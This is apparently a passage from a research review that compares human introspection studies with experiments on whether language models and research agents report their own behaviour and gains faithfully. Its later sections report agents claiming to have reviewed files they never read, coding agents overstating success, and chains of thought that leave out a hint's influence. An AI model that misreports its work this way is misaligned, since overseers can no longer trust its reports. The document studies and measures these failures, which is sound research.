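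The theory also suggests that such an agent will name the wrong change when a routine one, such as a lower learning rate, produced the gain and another is easier to explain. Nisbett and Wilson do, however, expect people to be accurate where a field teaches clear rules and gives continuing feedback, as when a mechanic decides whether a fault lies in the ignition or the carburettor. An agent should likewise do best on changes whose effects are well established. To test whether its explanation adds anything to common knowledge, one could give another model only a description of the changes, as with the observers in the job-applicant experiment, and ask which one caused the gain.

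### What people can report accurately

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave a different reply in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They asked what information a person could have available when speaking. On their account, people can report what they are currently attending to because it is in short-term memory. Someone who thinks aloud while solving a puzzle can therefore give a fairly accurate record of the steps. Later reports depend on what the person remembers, and a question about why something happened may ask for information the person never attended to, in which case people infer an answer.

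This explains much of the stocking result without implying that all self-reports are worthless. The shoppers had probably never thought about position, and the interviewers asked them afterward what had caused their choice, rather than what they were thinking as they chose. Nisbett and Wilson limit their claim to questions asked seconds or minutes after the event, and accept that people might give better answers if coached or interrupted during the process.

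A note that a research agent writes before or during an experiment is the equivalent of a person thinking aloud, so by analogy it is better evidence of what the agent was considering than a summary written afterwards.

### Reasons for choices that people never made

Nisbett and Wilson's evidence came from comparing groups, but showing that an individual's explanation is false requires a case where the stated reason cannot be the real one. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) created such cases with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a hidden card to hand people the face they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice.

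Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including people who said afterwards that they had noticed something raises the figure to no more than 26%. Swaps between very different faces were no easier to notice than swaps between similar ones. Participants with unlimited viewing time noticed more swaps than those who had two or five seconds, but they still missed most of them.

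Most people missed the swap and went on to explain a choice they had not made. Some of their reasons could only have come from the photograph in their hand. Someone who had picked a blonde, for example, might say they chose the face for its dark hair. Other reasons clearly came from the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn. Many reasons were too general to link to either face.

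Raters scored all the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a swap. They found no difference on any of the three between explanations that followed a swap and those that did not. A supervisor reading an agent's report has the same problem, because a specific and confident explanation may be no more accurate than a vague one.

Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the swap but said nothing out of politeness. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* cites later work in which many participants still missed such changes after researchers accounted for attention, engagement with the task and social effects. Researchers have since found the effect, which its discoverers call choice blindness, outside judgments of faces.

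A follow-up article, *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006), presents the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which psychologists had cited constantly but had not turned into a research programme. The method shows only that people can invent reasons when someone has falsified the outcome. Johansson and colleagues raise the more radical possibility that ordinary explanations are inventions too, but their experiment cannot establish this, because nobody knows the true reasons for the choices on pairs without a swap.

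### Comparing stated weights with measured ones

The human experiments that most resemble the grading of an agent's self-attributions use a method called policy capturing. A person judges many cases that differ on several factors. A doctor might decide whether to prescribe a drug to each of a hundred patients who differ in age, blood pressure and cholesterol. The researcher then fits an equation to the judgments:

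judgment = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ + error

Each x is the value of one factor in a case, and each b is the weight the person appears to give it. The researcher also asks the person to state the weights directly, such as by rating each factor's influence, and compares the stated weights with the fitted ones. Because the factors vary separately, or nearly so, across cases, the fitted weights serve as ground truth, as ablation results do. They also share the weaknesses of ablation results, such as when two factors usually rise and fall together and different standard measures of importance divide the credit between them differently.

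Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the early studies in 1971, mostly of clinical psychologists making diagnoses and stockbrokers rating shares. Every study that allowed the comparison found serious discrepancies between the weights people said they gave each factor and the weights fitted to their actual judgments. People tended to overstate the importance of minor factors and understate their reliance on a few major ones. An agent with the same habit would spread the credit over all its edits even when one edit produced most of the improvement, as one setting did in the solvers that Fawcett and Hoos studied.

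In the same review, Nisbett and Wilson noted that almost all of the studies had found at least some agreement between the two sets of weights. These studies were nearly the only evidence of accurate self-report they could find. They attributed the agreement to training. A clinician learns in class which test scores indicate a severe disorder, and could state those weights before seeing any patients.

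In one of the two experiments in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), researchers recorded which information 30 British family doctors looked at while deciding what to prescribe. The influences the doctors named resembled the information they had selected, but not the influences that a statistical analysis recovered from their decisions. The doctors may have known what they had paid attention to and mistaken it for what had swayed them, which fits Ericsson and Simon's account well. An agent that spent forty runs on the data filter and one on the learning rate could easily make the same mistake, crediting the filter with an improvement that the learning rate caused.

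People do better when they only have to recognise their own weights. In studies such as Reilly and Doherty's *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992), participants had moderate success in picking out their own policy from a set that included other people's. This suggests that some of the apparent lack of insight comes from the difficulty of expressing a way of judging in numbers. But success also depends on how much the policies in the set differ, which these studies did not account for. In a similar task, 32 family doctors were no better at recognising the policies they had stated than those researchers had derived statistically from their prescriptions.

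A mismatch between stated and fitted weights doesn't always mean that the person was wrong, because the fitted weights can also be inaccurate. *Comparing the Efficacy of Policy-Capturing Weights and Direct Estimates for Predicting Job Choice* obtained weights for 14 features of a job, using regression for some participants and asking others directly. Three weeks later, all the participants chose among hypothetical offers. The regression weights predicted these choices better on the assumption that people use a non-compensatory strategy, in which a strength in one feature cannot make up for a weakness in another. Without that assumption, the stated weights could predict the choices better.

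### When people know more than observers do

The strongest recent evidence that people know how they make choices comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They argue that studies from the 1970s and 1980s misjudged people by assuming that everyone uses a weighted sum of all the factors. Many people use shortcuts, such as deciding on one factor alone, and an equation that ignores the shortcut may give the wrong weights. In the new experiments, only 40% of participants used the full weighted sum.

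Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch, described by nine attributes that the researchers varied. Participants then stated how much weight they had given each attribute and which shortcuts they had used. The researchers fitted several models of choice to each person's decisions and compared the best-fitting weights with the stated ones. The correlation between them averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes and 0.57 in one with films. About half of the participants in the home experiments had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them.

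People were less accurate about how they chose. Between 35% and 47% identified the right combination of shortcuts, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

Morris and colleagues also repeated Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers, but gave the observers better evidence. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and could earn a bonus for working out that participant's weights. The observers' average correlation was still lower than the participants', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The participants evidently had some information that the record of their choices lacked.

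Morris and colleagues think the most likely source of this self-knowledge is direct introspection. People may instead have theories about themselves that strangers lack, as when a Manhattan resident knows that she cares unusually little about space. If so, observers of similar age and background should have guessed better. They did not, but this is only an indirect test. Nisbett and Wilson's theory can explain part of the result either way, because it allows that people have private knowledge of their intentions and of what they were paying attention to.

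The high accuracy surprised specialists. When Morris and colleagues described the home experiments to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average. Senior faculty guessed lowest, at 0.32, perhaps because the stocking experiment had influenced them too much.

It helped the participants that the attributes were listed in front of them and that the researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Results from other settings are less encouraging. For a student thesis, Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes, and then rank the attributes. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that their choices implied mattered most to them, and about 11% would do so by chance. But 27 choices are few for estimating nine weights, so measurement error may explain some of the mismatch. *Invisible Gorillas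 in the Mind* proposes testing what attention contributes by training people to attend to their own thinking and checking whether their stated weights become more accurate.

These results weaken the claim that people have little insight into their own choices, and researchers have since tested whether language models can report how much weight they give each attribute. But the participants' advantage was in reporting their own preferences. A research agent explaining what raised a score has to infer the cause from data, as the observers did, and its data are often worse. The observers could study 100 decisions in which nine attributes varied, while an agent that bundles three changes into one run has only the scores from before and after.

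### How machine-learning researchers explain their gains

Researchers who credit a design decision with a better score are doing the same task as an AI research agent. They are experts with a professional reason to be right, and they can run ablations, but they still make mistakes that go uncorrected for years.

One example concerns TRPO (2015) and PPO (2017), two methods of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Both limit how far each training step can change the program's behaviour. TRPO enforces an explicit limit, while PPO uses clipping, a simpler technique that removes the incentive for large changes. PPO, whose distinctive idea was clipping, usually scored higher and became the standard method.

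*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) describes nine details in the standard PPO program that were not part of the idea that gave PPO its name. PPO's inventors had described these details as minor or had not described them at all. They included rescaling the rewards, lowering the learning rate during training and choosing the network's starting values in a particular way. Most could also work with TRPO, so the researchers built PPO without the details and TRPO with them. They compared these two versions with standard PPO and TRPO on simulated robots that learn to move, where higher scores are better.

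| Simulated robot | TRPO | TRPO with the details | PPO without the details | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

The usual comparison was between the first column and the last, where PPO scores higher on every robot, by 501, 470 and 220 points. When neither method has the extra details, PPO leads by only 99 points on Hopper and 88 on Humanoid, and trails by 56 on Walker2d. When both have them, PPO leads by 242 on Walker2d and 47 on Hopper but trails by 224 on Humanoid. Most of the new algorithm's apparent advantage came from details that few readers of the paper would have noticed. No single figure captures the algorithm's own contribution, because its effect depends on whether those details are present.

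The plausibility theory would predict this error, because clipping was the new idea and had a clear rationale, while rescaling rewards looked like a routine implementation detail. A research agent that knows the literature has learned from papers that reflect the same sense of what makes an explanation plausible.

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt criticize papers for missing ablations. They add that listing several tweaks can make a paper look like more work even when only one of them matters. They separately criticize the related fault of presenting a guess about why a method works as an established fact.

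Their example is batch normalization, a widely used technique that rescales the values passing between the layers of a network during training. Its inventors showed in 2015 that it made training much faster. They said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", so that each layer no longer had to adapt to constantly changing inputs from the layers before it. Shibani Santurkar, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues tested this explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) by adding random noise after the rescaling, which made each layer's inputs shift more than in an ordinary network. The network still trained almost as well as with normal batch normalization, and much better than without it. The inventors were right that batch normalization helped, and an ablation would have confirmed it, but their explanation of how it helped was probably wrong.

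These cases became well known because the original explanations failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often human researchers misattribute their gains. That would require a sample of papers chosen without regard to the outcome, with the changes in each rerun separately. Without such a sample, there is no human error rate to compare with the rate for agents.

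## Experiments on language models that report on their own behaviour

Researchers have tested language models' self-reports in much the same way, with two advantages over psychologists. They can rerun a model on an edited question as often as they like, and when the model works as an agent, they have a log of its actions. Because of the log, an agent's claims about what it did are much easier to check than its claims about why.

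### Claims to have read every file

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a benchmark in which agents review a set of files and their reports are compared with their logs. The five tasks are auditing a billing service, reviewing a cloud configuration, deciding whether a payments service is ready for release, checking mathematical proofs, and planning a software team's work from its backlog. Each set of files is small enough for every tested model to take in at once, and the prompts contain no pressure to cut corners.

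Eight commercial models ran in their makers' command-line tools. Four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. This left 1,140 runs.

A program counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it had reached the agent. Even by this lenient standard, agents left some files unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent wrote a misleading report, either claiming a complete review or not disclosing the gap. The rate of misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, but did not mention the gap in another 65.9%.

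The measure compares the text of the report with the lines that reached the agent, so it doesn't require a judgement of intent. If a report claims that the agent read all 40 files and the log shows 31, the claim is false whether the agent lost count, assumed that a search had covered the rest, or was trying to look thorough. A judge model classified the wording of each report, but it did not have to decide what the agent believed, which a test for lying would require. The measure also doesn't assess the quality of the work, so an agent that reads half the files and says so has not overclaimed.

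Smyth and colleagues also planted between one and four defects in each scenario and counted how many the agents missed.

| What the agent read and reported | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read from every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and said so | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

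Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read from every file. The misses depended largely on what the agents had read, and the false claim did not cause them. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, partly because many of these runs came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. Their readers, however, knew that the review was incomplete.

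These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and used large, nested collections of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. They also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, and 69.3% of these overstated the agent's success. In one case, an agent correctly reported that it had added code to create missing database tables, but wrongly said that the tables would now exist by the time they were needed. The code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, and the user got the same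 errors again.

A second model can do much of this checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares a report with the log of the work that preceded it. On 419 of the sampled reports, the detector scored 93.06% on macro-F1, a measure that penalizes both missed problems and false alarms. The same model scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to find unfaithful claims in the same material.

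### Planting a hint and looking for it in the explanation

Researchers have no record of a model's reasons to compare with its explanation, so they supply a reason themselves and see whether the model mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without an added cue, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model chooses B only when the cue is present, the cue probably changed its answer. The researchers then check whether the model mentions the professor in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If the reasoning discusses only the subject matter, it has left out the cue's influence.

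This prompt ablation tests faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation matches what drove the output. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) also penalizes explanations that credit a cue that had no effect. Otherwise, a model could pass by mentioning every cue in the prompt.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach of adding a biasing hint to a prompt, such as an answer attributed to an authority, and checking whether the model's explanation mentions it. They found that the hints shifted models' answers without appearing in the explanations. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied the approach to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), when a hint changed the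 model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When reinforcement learning made a model exploit hints more often, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young then ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using six kinds of hint and 498 questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low figures from 2025 do not hold for all reasoning models. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the private reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. If the same is true of research agents, a supervisor who reads only the finished report will miss influences acknowledged only in the reasoning. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall results that differed by up to 12.9 points.

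Research agents get much of their information from files, logs and search results, so where a cue appears matters. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 open-weight models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. They gave each model evidence of a user's preference, such as a political leaning, and asked for advice on a related matter. The evidence was either in the user's message or, in identical words, in a tool's output. When the answer followed the preference, they checked whether the model had stated in its reasoning that it decided to tailor the answer.

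All 15 models stated this less often when the cue came from a tool, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). Models also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when a summary spelled it out. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. These were single exchanges about users' opinions, and Gema and colleagues wrote the tool calls themselves. Still, the result suggests that an agent's notes are least likely to record influences from the sources it uses most.

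Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can describe everything that happens in a large network. For some models, more than half of the explanations flagged by the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. Models also mentioned hints more often when allowed to generate more text, up to 90% of the time in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava's argument is a good reason not to dismiss the rest of an explanation that omits a hint, but it helps a supervisor less when the missing item is the one that changed the answer.

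### Explanations that help predict behaviour

Another test asks whether an explanation is useful. If a model says that it diagnosed heart disease because of the patient's age, someone who reads this should be better at predicting its diagnosis for a younger patient. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had five other models make such predictions with and without the explanation. They measured the improvement as a share of the largest one possible:

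gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

In tests on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy. They removed between 11.0% and 36.5% of the error, a gain of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For example, an increase in accuracy from 70% to 79% would remove 9 of the 30 points of error, or 30%.

A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access.

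Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Larger models may explain themselves better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own answer would change, then checked whether it did. Success rose by 12 points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trend among the open Qwen 3 models but no clear trend among commercial models.

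### Asking models for their decision weights

The best evidence that models can describe their own decision-making comes from experiments that first train them to weigh options in a way the researchers already know. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character had five random weights, such as how much Macbeth valued high ceilings or disliked noise. The models saw 50 of each character's choices but never the weights.

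The researchers then estimated the weights behind each model's new choices, as policy-capturing studies do with people, and asked the model in separate conversations to state its weights. The model could not work out the answer from common sense, because the weights were random, or from its earlier choices, because they were not in the same conversation. The table shows how closely the stated weights correlated with the weights estimated from the trained models' choices.

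| Model | Before any training | After learning to choose | After practice at reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Plunkett and colleagues gave the models practice by showing them the correct weights of half the characters, then tested them on the other half. The practice also helped the models report preferences that nobody had trained into them.

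A model can learn to choose well without learning to report accurately on its choices. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open Qwen3 models at different stages of training. Early in training, a 32-billion-parameter model's choices already followed the intended weights closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with its choices. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although its training had never included reporting. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also learned to choose well, but their reports tended to be the opposite of the truth.

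A language model processes text through a sequence of layers, and the accurate reporter stored the learned preferences five or six layers earlier than the inaccurate one. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that storing the preferences earlier lets the parts of the network that produce words use them. When they trained only the first 10 to 20 layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, its reports became markedly more accurate than when they trained every layer. They also compared 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, and found that the components used for choosing and for reporting overlapped more in the accurate reporters. Measuring this overlap might one day identify unreliable self-reports without a check on their content, but so far it has worked only on these artificial preferences.

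*Can LLMs Introspect?* credits Plunkett and colleagues with strong controls, but notes that the models may have stored knowledge about themselves during training instead of observing their decisions as they make them. A supervisor could still learn about an agent's habits from stored knowledge, but it would help less to explain a single unusual choice, such as one prompted by a misleading line in a log.

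### Training models to explain themselves

Practice at reporting weights is one example of a broader method, in which researchers measure what drives a model's behaviour and then train the model to state it. An early version, *Looking Inward* (2024), trained models to predict properties of their own answers, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B to say whether and how removing a hint would change its answer to a question. After training, it was exactly right 83.4% of the time, up from 8.9%. A Llama model of similar size, trained on the same facts about Qwen, reached 58.1%.

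A model trained this way might memorize a description of its old behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tested this using the slight shift in behaviour that training causes. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour while discouraging large shifts. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model described its new behaviour 79% of the time on questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements and 63% on refusals. A model that had only memorized its training answers would have described the old behaviour. When the researchers did not restrain the shifts, the explanations fit the old behaviour better than the new.

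These studies mostly use simple, known cues. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for causes that nobody had planted. An AI investigator found odd behaviour in a model's responses to real users, then edited the prompts to see what caused it. One model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. After the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in 1 of 30.

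Training on such experiments made two Qwen models much better at predicting whether a given edit would change their behaviour, including on kinds of prompt they had not seen in training. They became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had only read the same conversation. Training them to write free-form explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the behaviour but misled strong ones with specific, confident claims that were often wrong. Hase and Potts also found that gains were smaller outside the hint setting. Their training improved detection of a cue's influence by 35 points, but raised the accuracy of predictions about more general changes to a question by only 2.

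The evidence on privileged access also conflicts. Li and colleagues found that a model learned to explain itself better than another model could, but Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when two models were each trained on data about themselves and about the other. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites another negative result, in which models were no better at judging their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls the randomness of their output) than at judging other models'.

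Differences between the tasks may explain part of the conflict. In Li and colleagues' hint test, the model must name the answer it would give without the hint. It might do this by answering the question from scratch, which would give it an advantage over a different model without showing why it answers as it does.

### From an agent's choices to its scores

Supervisors could adapt the hint test to research agents. Suppose an agent keeps proposing stricter data filters, and its prompt contains a line that favours work on data. A supervisor could delete the line, restart the agent many times from the same point, and count how often it still proposes stricter filters. If it did so much less often, the line had influenced the choice, even if the agent gave a different reason under "motivation". Training in self-report might also let an agent report how strongly it prefers small, safe steps to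 risky ones, so that its supervisor could correct that preference.

Neither would show the agent why a score rose, because the gain arose in a separate model, which the agent can't introspect on. Researchers could instead train agents on the results of thousands of ablations, much as Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of prompt edits. The agents might then get better at judging which changes raise a score. But they would have learned this from evidence about machine learning, and another model could learn it from the same ablations.

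## Agents' predictions and diagnoses tested against the effects of their edits

Before an agent rewrites a harness, it can state what went wrong, why, and what its edit will change. The next run then shows whether the predicted change occurred.

### Forecasts attached to every edit

Lin and colleagues built such forecasts into AHE, the system whose component table appeared earlier. Three agents, all running on GPT-5.4, share the work in each round:

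1. A coding agent attempts each of the 89 tasks twice with the current harness.
2. From the second round on, the system compares the results with those of the round before, scores the forecasts that came with the latest edits, and reverts the edits that did not deliver.
3. A debugging agent reads the logs and writes a report on why each task succeeded or failed.
4. An editing agent reads these reports, changes the harness and adds an entry for each edit to a manifest, a structured file that the next round will use for scoring.

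Each entry gives the evidence of failure, the supposed cause, the fix, the tasks the edit should repair and the tasks it may break.

Precision is the share of predicted changes that occurred, and recall is the share of actual changes that the agent had predicted. If an agent names ten tasks it expects to fix and four of them improve, its precision is 40%. If eight tasks improved in all, its recall is 50%. A regression is a task that got worse. The table shows the forecasts' average precision and recall over nine rounds, next to Lin and colleagues' figures for random guessing.

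| Forecast | Precision | By guessing | Recall | By guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Regressions | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

The agent named 43 tasks as likely to get worse, and five of them did. Another 40 tasks that it had not named also got worse. Lin and colleagues conclude that the loop's self-attribution is "reliable for fixes but blind to regressions".

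Lin and colleagues call the forecasts "informative if noisy", which fits the results better than "reliable", the word used elsewhere in the same paper. Two thirds of the predicted fixes never appeared, and precision and recall for fixes ranged from almost zero in some rounds to almost 100% in others.

### A harder baseline

The agent's predictions of fixes were about five times as good as random guessing, but only because the random baseline was weak. It picks from all 89 tasks, including those that already pass, while the agent knows which tasks failed, and only those can be fixed. The baselines for regressions show how the guesses were drawn. Nine rounds of 89 tasks give 801 opportunities for a task to change. The 45 actual regressions are 5.6% of 801 and the 43 predicted ones are 5.4%, and these percentages match the two baselines exactly.

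A rough correction is to compare the agent with random guessing among only the tasks that failed. By the same arithmetic, the baselines for fixes imply about 52 actual fixes and 85 predicted ones, or roughly six and nine per round. The harness typically scored about 73%, so the failures amount to 24 tasks if each failed both attempts, or 48 if each failed only one. Guessing among those tasks would reach a precision of 12% to 24% and a recall of 20% to 39%. The agent's precision and recall were still higher, by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.8.

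The agent may have predicted regressions no better than chance. Picking 43 tasks at random from those that could get worse would give two or three correct predictions on average. It would give five or more about one time in ten, or one in four if most of the imperfect tasks had failed outright.

Luck affects the outcomes as well as the guesses. Over the nine rounds, about 52 tasks improved and 45 got worse. An unchanged harness would also produce similar numbers of improvements and regressions, because an agent that solves a task half the time will pass it in one round and fail it in another. Part of what Lin and colleagues describe as blindness to regressions may therefore be noise that no agent could have predicted.

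A forecast can also come true by chance. If an agent has a 50% chance of passing a task on each attempt and passed one of its two attempts, it has a 25% chance of passing both in the next round without any edit. The editing agent's instructions describe tasks the agent passes only some of the time as the most valuable to work on, so the editing agent had reason to name many of them in its forecasts.

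### Correct forecasts and correct causes

AHE often tests several edits in the same round, so when a task improves, any of them could be the cause. Before the fifth round, for example, the editing agent noticed that the coding agent sometimes produced a correct result and then deleted it while tidying up. It added a rule to the system prompt against resetting finished work, and it made the shell tool block commands that would delete that work. The agent predicted that both edits would fix the same four tasks. Three of them recovered fully and the fourth partly. The forecast was good, but because it was the same for both edits, the result doesn't show which one was responsible.

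The logs are better evidence here than the forecast. One of the four tasks was to write a program that renders an image. In both successful runs, the coding agent still issued the command that would have deleted the image, and the shell tool blocked it. The rule in the prompt had not prevented the mistake, so the improvement on this task came from the block. Only an ablation could show whether the rule helped with the other three tasks.

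An agent can also diagnose a problem correctly but fail to predict which tasks its edit will fix. After the first round, the editing agent concluded that the coding agent was checking its work against tests it had made up, such as counting rows, instead of the task's requirements. The editing agent added eight general rules to the prompt and listed 14 tasks it expected them to fix. The list did not include a database-recovery task that the coding agent had passed in one of two attempts before the edit and passed in both attempts in every later round. In the log of a successful run, the coding agent did what the new rules required, such as rereading the task and testing the same fields as the official checker. The scoring counts this as an unpredicted fix, although the editing agent's diagnosis appears to cover it.

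A later study, *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026), similarly requires the agent to name the tasks an edit should fix and those it may break. It presents a prediction that proved only partly correct as the typical case.

An agent could score well on such forecasts without understanding why the tasks failed, because it chooses which tasks to make predictions about and can pick ones that are already close to passing.

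### A failure chosen at random

Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, avoided this problem by using the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that keeps an archive of coding agents and produces new ones by changing the code of old ones. In most attempts, the system selects a parent agent and randomly draws one of the tasks that the parent failed. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 reads the log of that failure, including the results of hidden tests, and proposes a general improvement to the agent. A coding agent then writes the change, and the system tests the resulting child.

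If the failure guided the edit, the child should solve that task more often than the parent's other failed tasks. The difference is the edit's directedness:

d = Y(e) − average of Y over the parent's other failures

Here e is the failed task that prompted the edit, and Y is 1 for a task the child solves and 0 otherwise. Suppose the parent failed 21 tasks. If the child solves e and four of the other 20, d = 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. If it solves four of the others but not e, d = 0 − 4/20 = −0.2. Averaging d over many edits shows whether edits tend to fix the failures that prompted them.

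The test is fair because the task shown is drawn at random from the 21 failures. If that task had no influence on the edit and the child solves five of the 21, the chance that the task shown is among those five is 5/21, or 24%. Adding up these chances over all the edits gives the number of targets that the children should repair by luck. The calculation doesn't require estimating how hard the tasks are or how much the scores vary, since both affect the target and the other failures alike. The reasoning goes back to a 1943 experiment in which Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück asked whether mutations in bacteria arise in response to the threat that makes them useful.

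The logs contained 145 usable edits from six runs, each prompted by a target task that the parent agent had failed. The edited agents repaired 12 of the targets, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. They repaired 8.3% of targets and 11.6% of the parents' other failures, a difference of −3.3 percentage points (95% interval −8.2 to +2.0). In the main run on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, none of the 23 edits repaired its target. The test had a 96% chance of detecting a ten-point advantage and a 72% chance of detecting a six-point advantage, so it could have missed a small effect.

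An edit might still have suited the kind of task rather than the individual task, for instance by fixing a problem with the tools for one programming language. Rong He also checked for this and found no detectable advantage for failures in the same language or software project.

The proposals were often generic. Early in the main run, three different failures from two projects led to the same suggestion, to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. In some attempts in the SWE-bench runs, the system skipped the diagnosis and used a standing goal set by its designers, such as making the agent submit fewer empty answers. Edits with such a goal changed the score by 0.34 points on average, compared with 0.33 for edits that followed a diagnosis.

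### How a score can rise without good diagnoses

The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20% at the start of the run. But a typical edit in that run fixed about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. The average edit raised the score by 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2.

Selection can turn such edits into steady progress. If one edit adds six points and the next removes six, their average effect is zero, but a system that builds on the first and drops the second still improves. To estimate how much progress selection could produce, Rong He simulated each run 2,000 times with edits whose true effects averaged zero and varied as much as those of the real edits seemed to. The median best score in simulations of the main run was 51%, compared with 50% in the real run.

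In one variant of the system, every working child replaced its parent whether it was better or worse, so there was no selection on score. This variant's best score in 80 attempts was 23.3%, and the simulation gave 24%. The simulation shows that selection could have produced these results without any help from the diagnoses. It doesn't prove that this happened, particularly as the size of the simulated effects came from the same runs.

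Selection would have kept the same edits whatever reasons came with them. People reading the archive afterwards may still credit the reasoning for the higher scores, because each surviving edit comes with a reasoned account of a failure.

The system's developers may also have misread one of their own comparisons. Their agents did better when they edited themselves than when the original agent edited all its descendants, and the developers attributed the gap to compounding self-improvement. But in the logs, better agents did not make better edits. The self-editing agents produced a working child more often, in 49% of attempts on SWE-bench compared with 33% for the fixed editor, so there were more candidates to select from.

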